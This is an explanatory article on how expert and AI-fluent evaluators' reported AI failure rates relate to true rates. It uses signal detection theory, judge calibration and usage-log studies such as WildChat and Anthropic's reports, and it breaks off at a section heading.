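# Why expert evaluators report more AI failures, and what that means for oversight

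## What a reported failure rate measures

People who build, buy or study AI systems judge them largely by having reviewers check their outputs. A reviewer reads an answer, a summary or a piece of code and decides whether to mark it as a failure. The reported failure rate is the share of outputs that reviewers mark as failures. Sometimes the reviewer is a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Researchers call this "LLM-as-a-judge", and the rate is calculated the same way.

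When experts report more failures in an AI system than general users do, the difference can have several causes. Suppose that general users mark 18% of a chatbot's answers as failures and specialists mark 24%. The specialists may well have noticed faults that the general users missed. Or they may have asked harder questions, flagged answers on weaker evidence, or counted as failures some things that the general users would accept. The right response depends on the cause. If the specialists notice more faults, they should probably do more of the reviewing. If they only flag answers on weaker evidence, many of their extra flags are mistakes.

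### Two kinds of expertise

In research on AI, "expert" can mean someone with domain expertise or someone with AI fluency. Domain expertise is knowledge of the subject of the AI's output, such as a tax lawyer's knowledge of tax law. AI fluency is skill in working with AI systems on any subject, which includes framing requests, knowing when to push back, and knowing what kinds of mistakes to expect. A person can have one without the other, and the two may raise reported failure rates in different ways.

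Domain expertise most directly affects whether a reviewer can recognise a fault at all. *What Does It Take to Research with AI?* (2026), a review of the skills that researchers need, found that the literature mentions domain expertise and oversight of AI outputs more often than any other competency, because spotting subtle errors and misleading claims takes subject knowledge. *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (2026) distinguishes surface validation, which covers obvious errors, coherence and general plausibility, from substantive validation, which covers errors that only someone who knows the field would recognise. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), domain experts tested a system that answers questions about scholarly papers, and one of them noticed an inconsistency that arose because the system had not recognised that two states were mutually exclusive.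 A reader from outside the field would have had little reason to question it. When the system supplied full citations, however, only one in ten of the experts set out to check them, and the others came across the incorrect ones by accident.

Two recent studies infer AI fluency from how people behave in conversations with chatbots. Anthropic's *AI fluency index* tracks a list of behaviours across a large sample of conversations. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, took a similar approach to WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They found signs of failure in 64% of the most fluent users' conversations and 24% of the least fluent users'. They note that they did not measure how much users knew about the subjects they raised, so their result is not evidence about doctors or lawyers checking AI work in their own fields.

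In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) test people's use of AI separately from their knowledge of the job by supplying every fact the work requires. They also cite a systematic review that found 16 scales of AI literacy, only three of which tested performance. Most scales ask people to rate themselves, so a study that uses one to sort its reviewers may in effect sort them by confidence.

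Neither kind of expertise guarantees that an evaluator reads the output, and an expert who doesn't read it can't catch its failures. In the think-aloud study *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), domain experts understood the finished work more than twice as well as novices on average, but the experts varied very widely. One expert with low understanding handed the whole job to three AI subagents and ran out of time before reviewing the final output.

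### The arithmetic of flags

A reported failure rate depends on three quantities. The true failure rate, p, is the share of outputs that are in fact faulty under a stated standard, where a standard is a definition of what counts as a failure. The hit rate, H, is the share of faulty outputs that the reviewer flags. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer flags. Faulty outputs contribute pH to the flags, sound outputs contribute (1 − p)F, and the reported rate r is the sum:

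r = pH + (1 − p)F

If a fifth of the outputs are faulty, and a reviewer catches half of those and wrongly flags a tenth of the rest, the reported rate is r = 0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.18. This is close to the true 20% only because the reviewer's two kinds of mistake nearly cancel. Out of 1,000 outputs, the reviewer misses 100 faulty ones and flags 80 sound ones. A reviewer with the same false-alarm rate who catches 80% of the faults reports 24%, which is further from the true rate. A reported rate can therefore move away from the true rate as reviewing improves.

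*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows when a reported rate is too high or too low. The paper covers AI judges that score a model's accuracy, so its equation is written for correct outputs. Rewritten for faulty ones, the equation shows that the reported failure rate is too high when the true rate p is below F / (F + 1 − H) and too low when p is above it. In the paper's example, a judge catches 70% of incorrect answers (H = 0.7) and wrongly rejects 10% of correct ones (F = 0.1), which puts the threshold at a true failure rate of 25%.

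Anyone who knows H and F can run the equation backwards:

p = (r − F) / (H − F)

For the reviewer who reports 18%, this gives (0.18 − 0.10) / (0.50 − 0.10) = 0.20, the true rate. Lee and colleagues credit the correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. Its classic use is to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. H and F cannot be worked out from the reported rate, so they have to come from a calibration set, a batch of outputs whose correctness someone has settled independently and which the reviewer then judges.

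Even with a calibration set, the inversion multiplies any error in r by 1 / (H − F). An error of one percentage point in r shifts the estimate of p by 1.4 points for a reviewer with H = 0.80 and F = 0.10, but by ten points for a reviewer with H = 0.20 and the same F. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) makes this point about AI judges, whose corrected scores can have very wide margins of error when H − F is small. If H equals F, the reviewer flags faulty and sound outputs at the same rate, so r equals F whatever the value of p, and no correction is possible. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out that the formula also gives a negative rate whenever r falls below F. For example, if a reviewer with H = 0.50 and F = 0.10 flagged 7% of a batch, the formula would imply that −7.5% of it was faulty.

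A reported failure rate of zero may mean that there were no faults, or that the reviewer missed all of them. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge checking AI agents that carry out transactions for customers. The judge reported no defects in one set of data, and the paper concludes that nobody could infer any limit on the true rate from that figure without independent human labels.

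The inversion also assumes that H and F stay the same from the calibration set to the outputs of interest. Lee and colleagues show that the correction then still works when p changes, which is useful because test batches often contain more or fewer faults than calibration batches. But H is an average over the faults in the batch, so it depends on which kinds of faults are there. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that grades teaching videos, the researchers planted errors in the system's gradings and asked experts how far they agreed with each grading. The experts caught 51% of the planted false positives and 40% of the planted false negatives, so a different mix of the two would have given a different H for the same experts. If planted faults are easier to see than natural ones, H will be too high and the corrected failure rate too low.

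### Evidence, threshold and sensitivity

The hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F rise and fall together. A reviewer who flags everything has a perfect hit rate but also a false-alarm rate of 100%. Telling whether one reviewer is better than another, or only readier to flag, requires a model of how the two rates arise. Signal detection theory provides one. *Acoustics Today* (2021) traces it to the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan in the 1950s, where Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall wrote mathematical papers on ideal detectors and Spike Tanner, John Swets and David Green applied the ideas to human perception. One early application was to radar operators, who had to decide whether a blip on a noisy screen was a plane. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) notes that researchers have only recently applied the theory to human oversight of AI.

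Here the signal is a faulty output. Under the theory, every output gives the reviewer some amount of evidence of a fault, such as a figure that looks off or a claim that conflicts with what the reviewer knows. Faulty outputs give more evidence on average, but some look fine, and some sound outputs look suspicious. Plotted from "no sign of a fault" to "obvious fault", the evidence forms two overlapping bell curves, with sound outputs on the left and faulty outputs on the right. The reviewer sets a threshold and flags every output beyond it. H is the share of faulty outputs past the threshold, and F is the share of sound outputs past it.

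Two numbers describe this picture. Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations. The threshold, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the peaks. Both follow from H and F:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −0.5 [z(H) + z(F)]

For a proportion H, z(H) is the point on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean, that has a share H of the curve's area below it. Half of the area lies below the mean, so z(0.50) = 0. Similarly, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.10) is −1.28.

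To derive the formulas, we can place the peak of the sound curve at 0 and the threshold at t. The share of sound outputs beyond t is F, so t = −z(F). The faulty curve peaks at d', and the share of it beyond t is H, so z(H) = d' − t. Substituting for t gives d' = z(H) − z(F). The midpoint between the peaks is d'/2, and c is t minus this midpoint, or t − d'/2. For the reviewer with H = 0.50 and F = 0.10, t is 1.28, d' is 1.28 and c is 0.64.

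A d' of zero means the reviewer cannot tell faulty outputs from sound ones. A positive c means the reviewer needs more evidence than a neutral reviewer before flagging an output, and a negative c means the reviewer needs less. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, warn that some authors omit the minus sign in c, which reverses its meaning, so it helps to check each study's convention before comparing results. They also address the case of a reviewer who catches every fault in a test, which makes H equal to 1 and z(H) infinite. One common remedy adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of faulty items, and treats false alarms the same way. Ten hits out of ten then become 10.5 out of 11, or 0.95.

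Simple accuracy is a poor substitute for these measures. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) compares two people on a memory test. One has a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, the other 98% and 50%. Their overall accuracy is 84% and 74%, yet both have a d' of about 2. They discriminate equally well, but the second says "yes" far more often. Scoring only hits would be even worse than scoring accuracy, because it would put the second person well ahead. Peh and colleagues conclude that a test of how well people check AI work rewards suspicion if it scores only the errors they catch.

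A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold at a given sensitivity. A reviewer who becomes more willing to flag outputs moves up and to the right along the same curve, while one who gets better at telling faulty outputs from sound ones moves to a higher curve. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty output gives the reviewer more evidence of a fault than a randomly chosen sound one. An area of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and an area of 1 means the reviewer separates the two perfectly.

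In *EduPanel*, experts flagged 44% of planted errors and 10% of correct outputs, if a score of 2 or lower on the agreement scale counts as a flag. These rates give a d' of about 1.13 and a c of about 0.72, which means the experts were moderately good at telling errors from correct outputs and fairly reluctant to flag either. The study reported an area under the curve of 0.77, close to the 0.79 that the theory predicts from that d'.

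The prediction assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide, which Stanislaw and Todorov call particularly suspect. Testing this equal-variance assumption takes more than a single pair of H and F. Graded ratings can provide the data, because each cut on the rating scale gives another point on the ROC curve. For AI outputs, the faulty curve may well be wider than the sound one, since faulty outputs range from glaring nonsense to a single wrong digit. If it were 1.5 times as wide, a reviewer who only relaxed the threshold, raising F from 0.10 to 0.30, would appear to drop from a d' of 1.28 to about 1.03. Small differences in d' between reviewers with very different thresholds are therefore weak evidence that one is better at telling faulty outputs from sound ones.

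### Four ways from 18% to 24%

Suppose the novices are the reviewers in the opening puzzle who report a failure rate of 18%, with p = 0.20, H = 0.50 and F = 0.10. Each of the following changes alone produces a group of experts who report 24%. The numbers are hypothetical, and H and F for the lower threshold are rounded.

| Reviewers | p | H | F | d' | c | Correct flags per 1,000 outputs | False alarms per 1,000 outputs | Reported rate |
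|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.28 | 0.64 | 100 | 80 | 18% |
| Experts: better detection | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2.12 | 0.22 | 160 | 80 | 24% |
| Experts: lower threshold | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 1.28 | 0.39 | 120 | 120 | 24% |
| Experts: harder tasks | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.28 | 0.64 | 175 | 65 | 24% |
| Experts: wider standard | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.28 | 0.64 | 175 | 65 | 24% |

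With better detection, all 60 of the extra flags per 1,000 outputs are correct. But c also falls, from 0.64 to 0.22, even though these experts are no more likely than the novices to flag a sound output. The cut-off is still 1.28 standard deviations above the peak of the sound curve, but the midpoint from which c is measured has moved because the faulty curve is further away. A drop in c between groups with different sensitivity is therefore weak evidence that anyone has become more suspicious.

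If the experts differ from the novices only in using a lower threshold, they are on the same ROC curve and are no better at telling faulty outputs from sound ones. Of their 60 extra flags, 20 are correct and 40 are false alarms, and half of all the outputs they flag are sound. Whether the lower threshold is worse depends on how harmful a missed fault is compared with a false alarm.

If experts give the AI system harder tasks, it fails more often, and the reported failure rate rises even though the reviewing hasn't changed. Here the reported rate rises from 18% to 24% while the true rate rises from 20% to 35%. The reported rate understates the increase because reviewers catch only half of the faults. In practice H might also fall, because faults in difficult work are often harder to see. If H fell to 0.40, a reported rate of 24% would correspond to a true rate of 47%.

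Under a wider standard, the experts judge the same outputs as the novices and have the same H and F, but theirs are measured against their own definition of a failure. That definition counts another 15 outputs in every 100 as failures. The row is identical to the one for harder tasks, so a researcher who knew p, H and F for both groups could not tell these two explanations apart without also knowing whether the groups had judged the same outputs.

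The reported rate alone is not enough to tell the four explanations apart. Putting 24% into the inversion with the novices' H and F gives p = 0.35 in every case. That is correct for harder tasks and for a wider standard, but wrong for the other two explanations, where the true rate is still 20%. In real groups, more than one explanation will apply, and the effects can cancel, so groups with different skill can report the same rate. For example, experts with a d' of 2.12 who were more reluctant to flag, with H about 0.69 and F about 0.05, would report roughly 18%, the same as the novices, while catching far more of the faults and raising half as many false alarms.

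### Threshold, standard and the word "criteria"

Much writing on this subject would say that experts "apply stricter criteria" both when they have a lower threshold and when they have a wider standard. In signal detection theory, the criterion is the threshold, meaning the amount of evidence a reviewer needs before flagging an output. In ordinary usage, criteria are the standard, meaning the conditions an output has to meet. Checking the facts can settle a disagreement over thresholds, but not one over standards. Suppose a lawyer and a layperson review an AI summary of a contract. If the lawyer flags a date because it looks wrong and the layperson lets it pass, checking the contract ends the disagreement, because they differed over how much doubt justifies a flag. If both see that the summary leaves out the termination clause, but only the lawyer calls that a failure, more evidence won't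 help, because they disagree about what a summary has to contain.

Published papers often leave unclear whether they mean an evaluator's threshold or standard. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) attributes differences between evaluators of AI answers partly to "personal thresholds for what counts as good enough", where "thresholds" suggests the first and "what counts as good enough" the second. Stanislaw and Todorov write that two tests for the same mental disorder may use "different criteria for determining when the disorder is actually present". They mean different cut-offs, but a clinician could easily think they mean different definitions of the disorder. "Strict" and "lenient" are also confusing. In everyday speech, a strict marker flags a lot, but the theory says that a reviewer who flags a lot has a liberal criterion. Peh and colleagues use the everyday sense when they describe over-reliance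 on AI as a criterion "too lenient for the stakes"; in the theory's terms, someone who lets faults through has a conservative criterion. "Low threshold" and "high threshold" avoid this confusion.

The confusion also affects the numbers. Suppose an analyst scores the experts by the novices' narrower standard instead of their own. Every flag on the 15 outputs in 100 that fail only by the experts' standard now counts as a false alarm. The experts' measured false-alarm rate rises from 10% to 17.5%, their d' falls from 1.28 to 0.93, and their c falls from 0.64 to 0.47. The analyst would report that the experts are worse than novices at telling good outputs from bad and more willing to flag outputs, when the groups differ only in how they define a failure.

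## Harder tasks: why fluent chatbot users meet more failures

People who are good at using chatbots tend to give them harder tasks, which could explain at least some of the extra failures they see.

Most of the evidence on this comes from usage logs, which record conversations people had with AI systems for their own purposes. Logs are plentiful and show what people really ask for. But users in a log rarely see the same outputs, so a difference in failure rates between two groups could come from their tasks, the users themselves, or how someone later labelled the failures.

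### The WildChat study

The WildChat project collected conversations by giving anonymous users free access to ChatGPT. Potts and Sudhof sampled 1,000 English-language conversations from each month between May 2023 and July 2025 and ended up with 26,958. Two clusters in the sample could have distorted the comparison. One consists of 4,335 conversations that used a prompt template for the image generator Midjourney, which went viral in 2023. The other consists of 1,654 conversations that seem to come from someone who used the free service to run a chatbot in a gaming group. Nearly all of the Midjourney conversations were classified as moderately fluent and most of the gaming ones as minimally fluent. The main analyses exclude both clusters and cover the remaining 20,969 conversations.

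Language models did all the labelling. Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked each conversation for 17 behaviours that suggest fluency and 7 that suggest a lack of it, and rated the user's fluency as high, moderate, low or minimal. Highly fluent users typically refined their requests over several rounds, while passively accepting the answer was the strongest single sign of low or minimal fluency. Claude also rated the complexity of each task from 1 to 5. Other models then checked for signs of failure.

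The high-fluency group had a failure rate of 64% and an average task complexity of 3.1, compared with 24% and 1.5 for the minimal-fluency group. In 93% of high-fluency conversations, the user treated the AI as a collaborator, going back and forth with it, while under 1% of minimal-fluency users did so.

All of these labels describe conversations, not people. A professional programmer who asks ChatGPT one quick question about a recipe gives the labelling model almost no evidence of fluency, and may well count as a minimal-fluency user for that conversation. So "fluent users" here means people who behaved fluently in the conversation being labelled.

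### Failures that users react to

Potts and Sudhof divide failures by whether the user openly reacts to them. In a visible failure, the user corrects the AI, complains, asks pointedly for clarification or repeats the request. In an invisible failure, the output is wrong, off-target or inadequate, but the user gives no sign of a problem. Conversations that contain both kinds are classed as mixed.

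In the paper, 59% of failures were visible and 22% invisible for high-fluency users, compared with 12% and 86% for minimal-fluency users. The remaining failures were mixed. Multiplying these percentages by each group's failure rate gives shares of all that group's conversations.

| Fluency | Any failure | Visible only | Mixed | Invisible only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 64% | 38% | 12% | 14% |
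| Minimal | 24% | 3% | under 1% | 21% |

The whole 40-point gap comes from conversations in which the user reacted to a failure. Conversations with only invisible failures, meaning ones that drew no reaction, were less common among fluent users, at 14% against 21% for minimal-fluency users. But mixed conversations also contain a failure that the user let pass. Counting those, 26% of high-fluency conversations had at least one failure that drew no reaction, compared with 21% of minimal-fluency ones.

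"Invisible" describes the transcript, and the user may still have noticed the failure. Someone who spots a false date, fixes it in their own document and closes the window leaves no sign of having noticed in the log. Potts and Sudhof modelled their fluency labels on the *AI fluency index* from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic (2026) lists this problem among the index's limits, since people may check a claim against their own knowledge without typing anything.

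The label can also err in the other direction, by marking successful conversations as failures. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, an earlier analysis of 100,000 WildChat conversations, Potts and Sudhof (2026) sorted invisible failures into eight types. The most common was the "walkaway", in which the user leaves without complaining and with the request unresolved. They told the labelling model that "the absence of a signal IS the signal". A walkaway also requires the final answer to fall short, but the user's silence is little evidence of that, because satisfied people often leave without a word too. In the fluency study, walkaways were most closely associated with minimal-fluency users, so some of that group's 21% may be false alarms.

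### How the mix of tasks changes a failure rate

A group's overall failure rate depends on its mix of tasks, so a group that sees proportionally fewer failures on every kind of task can still have a higher overall rate. Suppose novices see failures on 20% of easy tasks and 70% of hard ones, while fluent users see failures on 15% and 60%. If 10% of novices' tasks are hard, compared with 80% of fluent users', the overall failure rate is 25% for novices and 51% for fluent users.

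| | Novices | Fluent users |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on easy tasks | 20% | 15% |
| Failure rate on hard tasks | 70% | 60% |
| Share of tasks that are hard | 10% | 80% |
| Overall failure rate | 25% | 51% |
| Overall failure rate if half the tasks were hard | 45% | 37.5% |

The novices' overall failure rate is 0.90 × 20% + 0.10 × 70% = 25%. The fluent users' is 0.20 × 15% + 0.80 × 60% = 51%, about twice as high, even though the AI fails them less often on both kinds of task. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It would disappear if both groups had the same mix of tasks. If half of the tasks were hard, for example, the novices' rate would be 45% and the fluent users' 37.5%.

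The size of the corrected gap depends on which mix of easy and hard tasks the analyst uses. It is 5.5 points with the novices' mix and 9 points with the fluent users' mix. In this example, fluent users have better overall results with any mix because they do better on both kinds of task. If they did better on easy tasks and worse on hard ones, which group looked better would depend on the mix.

Two categories are also a crude measure of difficulty. A fluent user's hard task might be a data pipeline with six constraints, while a novice's might be a long essay. If fluent users' tasks are harder than novices' tasks in the same category, the adjustment is too small, and fluent users will look worse than they are. A five-point scale has the same problem to a smaller degree.

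Potts and Sudhof also note that fluent users' successful conversations were more complex than novices', and conclude that fluent users are better at complex tasks. The comparison can't show this, because fluent users also attempt many more hard tasks. Even if the fluent users in the example failed at the same rates as novices on tasks of the same difficulty, 60% of their successes would be on hard tasks, compared with 4% of novices' successes.

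### Adjusting for complexity

For a proper adjustment, Potts and Sudhof use a logistic regression. It estimates how much each factor changes the odds of success when the other factors stay the same. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a success rate of 76% means odds of about 3.2. Success here means that the labelling found no sign of failure anywhere in the conversation. With fluency running from 1 (minimal) to 4 (high), the fitted equation is:

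log-odds of success = 2.087 + 0.111 × fluency − 0.517 × complexity − 0.236 × turns − 0.005 × fluency behaviours + domain term

The domain term accounts for differences in success rates between subject areas. The count of fluency behaviours makes no significant difference. Raising e to the power of each of the other coefficients gives a multiplier for the odds of success, which is about 1.12 for each level of fluency, 0.60 for each point of complexity and 0.79 for each turn of the conversation.

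For a four-turn conversation at complexity 3 in a typical domain, the equation gives a minimal-fluency user a 43% chance of success and a high-fluency user a 51% chance. In the raw comparison, the fluent users succeeded in 36% of conversations and the minimal-fluency users in 76%, so the adjustment reverses the gap.

However, much of that reversal seems to depend on the adjustment for turns. For a one-turn conversation at complexity 1.5, the minimal group's average, the equation predicts a 77% success rate, close to the actual 76%. For a one-turn conversation with a high-fluency user at complexity 3.1, it predicts 67%, far above the actual 36%. The prediction falls that low only if the conversation runs to about six turns. This rough calculation from averages suggests that longer conversations account for more of the raw gap than harder tasks do. Complexity alone would explain the gap only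 if each point counted about twice as much as it does in the fitted equation.

Adjusting for the number of turns can mislead because failures can add turns. When an answer falls short, a fluent user will often try again, which lengthens the conversation. A novice who reaches a sixth turn has probably run into a problem, while a fluent user may just be polishing a draft. Comparing the two at equal length therefore makes the fluent user look more successful, regardless of the quality of the answers.

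A small study with a different method supports this worry. In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) asked college students to submit their ChatGPT conversations along with notes on what they had wanted and whether they had got it. The researchers counted a failure only when the student's notes or rating indicated one. Across 194 conversations, students reported failure in 30% of those with follow-up prompts and 12% of those without. Failed conversations averaged 6.1 user turns, compared with 3.1 for the others. One student stopped after a long coding session because "it was too much work to continue troubleshooting". The students chose which conversations to submit, so the rates may not be typical, but their notes describe failures that led to extra turns.

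Omitting turns from the regression would cause a different problem, because a longer conversation gives the AI more chances to fail. If every answer had an independent 10% chance of a fault, a conversation with one answer would contain a fault 10% of the time, and one with eight answers 57% of the time. Fluent users would then have more failed conversations even if each answer they got were just as good. Comparing only the first answer in each conversation would avoid both problems, because the user has not yet had a chance to react. Researchers could do this with the WildChat transcripts, which are public.

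The regression also doesn't control for the date or the ChatGPT version. WildChat's models ranged from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4.1-mini, and minimal-fluency conversations became more common over the period. Better models may therefore explain some of the minimal-fluency users' low failure rate.

### Labels that share their evidence

More fundamentally, the fluency labels and the failure labels draw on the same behaviour. A user who pushes back against a poor answer is more likely to be labelled fluent, and the conversation is also more likely to be labelled a failure, because the models used to find failures record whether the user corrects the AI, expresses frustration or repeats a request. Some association between fluency and failure would therefore appear even if the AI performed equally well for everyone.

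Suppose that half of the conversations in each group contain a fault, and that fluent users react to 70% of the faults and novices to 10%. Suppose also that the labelling models catch every fault that draws a reaction and half of the rest, with no false alarms. They would then report failures in 42.5% of the fluent users' conversations and 27.5% of the novices'. The 15-point gap would arise entirely because fluent users react more often, which helps the models catch more faults.

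Conversation length also affects both labels. In Potts and Sudhof's larger sample, 63% of conversations had only one message from the user. Someone who sends one message can't refine a request or object to an answer, so a fluency rating based on such behaviour partly measures conversation length. The *AI fluency index* covers only conversations with several exchanges, and even there users who refined their requests were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning as users who didn't. Anthropic notes that these behaviours may share a cause, such as the complexity of the task.

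The study also didn't measure domain expertise, so it can't show whether users push back because they are skilled with AI or because they know the subject. A user who tells ChatGPT that a formula is wrong may simply know the formula.

### Agreement between models is not accuracy

The failure labels come from a two-stage method that Potts and Sudhof developed in their earlier study. In the first stage, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) tag each conversation with signals. Fifty signals concern the AI, such as a factual error or a missed intention, and thirteen concern the user. In the second stage, Opus 4.6 uses a short report of these tags, without the conversation itself, to label whether the conversation failed and, if so, whether the failure was visible.

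The researchers labeled conversations from the report of tags alone because this produced the most agreement between models. They had Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 label 10,000 conversations in three ways and compared the results using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match. When both models used only the transcripts, kappa was 0.62. When both used only the report, kappa was 0.84, and they gave the same label 94% of the time. Adding the transcript to the report lowered kappa to 0.77.

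Two models can agree on a wrong label. If neither detects that a cited court case doesn't exist, both will pass the answer that cites it, and the agreement score will go up. Both models work from the same report, which makes this more likely because any mistake in the tags reaches both. The tags were less consistent than the final labels. Kappa was only 0.49 for the factual-error tag, which is probably the closest to what a subject expert would check.

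Agreement is useful to Potts and Sudhof because they want to describe broad patterns rather than judge individual conversations. They reviewed transcripts by hand while working out their categories, and argue that the labelling models can reliably detect failures because those models are much more capable than the ones in WildChat. But they don't report a hit rate or false-alarm rate from a calibration set, so readers can't convert the 64% and 24% into true failure rates.

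The earlier study also tested whether the results would carry over to newer systems. The researchers took 2,000 WildChat conversations with a single user message and generated new answers with Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4. The reported failure rate was 41.7% for the original answers and below 10% for the newer models' answers, so the WildChat failure rates are too high for more recent models.

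Some of the drop could also come from the labelling. Opus 4.6 was now judging its own answers and those of similar models, so the capability gap that Potts and Sudhof rely on had mostly disappeared. If Opus misses the kinds of mistakes it makes itself, the reported rate falls further than the true rate. Potts and Sudhof also found that most of the remaining failures were invisible, but a user who sends only one message can't react to a failure in a later one. The rerun also leaves out the long conversations typical of fluent users, so it can't show whether the gap between fluent users and novices remains.

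### Do experienced users fail more elsewhere?

*Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026), a report on a million Claude conversations from November 2025, supports half of the task-difficulty explanation. Success, as judged by Claude itself, fell as tasks got harder. Claude rated 78% of requests for help with everyday personal matters as successful, against 61% of requests for help with software. In requests through the company's programming interface, success fell from about 60% for tasks that would take a person less than an hour to about 45% for tasks of five hours or more.

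The same report found a similar pattern across countries. Success rates were lower in countries where users' prompts took more years of education to understand, and Anthropic suggests that more educated populations may attempt harder tasks. Across US states, success rates were higher where prompts took more education to understand, but this relationship disappeared after adjustment for other factors. Country averages are also weak evidence about individual users.

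The explanation holds in full only if experienced users also have more failures overall. In *Learning curves*, a later report in the same series, Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with everyone else. The longer-standing users brought more demanding work, judging by the education needed to understand their prompts, but their conversations succeeded about 5 percentage points more often. The advantage fell to about 3 points when users were compared within the same narrowly defined task, and rose to about 4 with further controls for the model, the type of use and the country.

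Longer-standing users' lead shrank when similar tasks were compared. If harder tasks had been holding these users back, the lead should have widened. The tasks they chose were therefore probably, on balance, ones that Claude was somewhat more likely to get right, perhaps because people learn from experience what an AI system is good at. Anthropic notes in *Economic primitives* that because users choose their own tasks, observed success partly reflects their judgement about what will work. Fluent users may take on harder tasks while also avoiding the ones they expect to fail.

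The lead may be weak evidence of the effect of experience, though. People who got poor results may have stopped using Claude before the six months ended, and Anthropic had no data on those who left. Early adopters may also be more technical to begin with.

Programming provides the clearest contrast with WildChat. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, a tool in which Claude writes and runs software on the user's instructions. A model rated each user's expertise at the task, which is closer to domain expertise than to AI fluency. An accountant who has never used Python could count as an expert if they told Claude exactly which rules an accounting script must enforce. A session counted as a "verified success" only if the user was judged to have achieved their aim and there was firm evidence, such as passing tests.

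Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, while users rated intermediate or above did so in 28% to 33%. These figures come from comparing sessions with the same kind of work, subject, month and estimated value, by users in the same broad type of occupation. Experts also less often ran into trouble, meaning clear evidence of a problem such as an error, a failed test or a frustrated user. The average estimated value of a troubled session roughly doubled from the bottom of the expertise scale to the top. Experts reached verified success in 15% of their troubled sessions, compared with 4% for novices.

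Part of the disagreement with WildChat comes from how the two studies count failures. Potts and Sudhof treat a conversation as failed if it contains any sign of failure, which can include a mistake the user catches and the AI corrects. Anthropic asks whether the person had got what they wanted by the end. If an expert catches five errors and finishes with working software, the conversation could count as a failure for Potts and Sudhof but a success for Anthropic. This can't be the whole explanation, because the experts also had less trouble along the way. The Claude Code sessions also used newer models than the WildChat conversations, and programmers can test their results as they go.

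The expertise ratings in the programming study are also partly circular, which may work in the experts' favour. The model rated users partly by whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them, so a user could look more expert because the session went smoothly.

Taken together, the logs make it likely that harder tasks account for some of the extra failures in fluent users' WildChat conversations, but they don't show how many. The Claude data show that experienced users can bring harder work and still have fewer failures, so skill and ambition don't necessarily raise the failure rate.

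### When difficulty hides the faults

Harder tasks can lower the hit rate as well as raise the true failure rate, and two of these studies contain signs of it.

Potts and Sudhof fitted a second regression to the 6,917 conversations with a failure to predict whether the failure was visible. Each additional level of fluency roughly doubled the odds of a visible failure, although the overlap between the labels probably inflates that figure. Each additional point of complexity multiplied the odds by 0.63. So at the same fluency and conversation length, users were less likely to react to a failure when the task was more complex.

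The *AI fluency index* reports a similar pattern. When Claude produced something substantial, such as a document, program or interactive tool, users gave more detailed instructions but were 5.2 percentage points less likely to point out missing context and 3.7 points less likely to check facts. Anthropic suggests that users may check polished work less because it looks finished, though they may also have tested it outside the conversation.

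The two effects of difficulty can nearly cancel out. Suppose an AI system fails on 20% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones. A reviewer catches 80% of the failures on easy tasks but only 40% on hard ones, and wrongly flags 10% of sound outputs on both. The reported failure rate is 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 24% for easy tasks and 0.60 × 0.40 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 28% for hard ones. It rises by only four percentage points, although the true rate triples. If the reviewer caught only 30% of the failures on hard tasks, the reported rate there would be 22%, and the AI would seem to do better on hard tasks than on easy ones.

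Because of this error, an adjustment for difficulty based on reported failures will underestimate how much harder the hard tasks are, and the underestimate will be larger for reviewers who miss more failures. Giving every evaluator the same outputs removes differences in task mix, but evaluators will still differ in how many faults they can spot. In the *MonitrLLM* study, one student noticed that ChatGPT had taken some section numbers from an older edition of a source. Ojewale and colleagues point out that someone without knowledge of the subject could easily have missed this.

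## Better detection: when experts see faults that others miss

Experts may report more failures because they notice faults that other people miss. To show this, researchers have to give experts and novices the same outputs, know in advance which ones are faulty, and count false alarms as well as correct flags. The experts are better at detecting faults if they flag a larger share of the faulty outputs without a matching rise in false alarms.

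The ROC curve shows how much the false-alarm rate would rise if evaluators caught more faults only by lowering their threshold. The novices in the earlier example catch 50% of faults and wrongly flag 10% of sound outputs, which gives a d' of 1.28. If they lowered their threshold until they caught 80% of faults, they would wrongly flag about 33% of sound outputs. Experts who catch 80% and wrongly flag 20% have twice the novices' original false-alarm rate, but they are better detectors, with a d' of 1.68.

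### What expertise supplies

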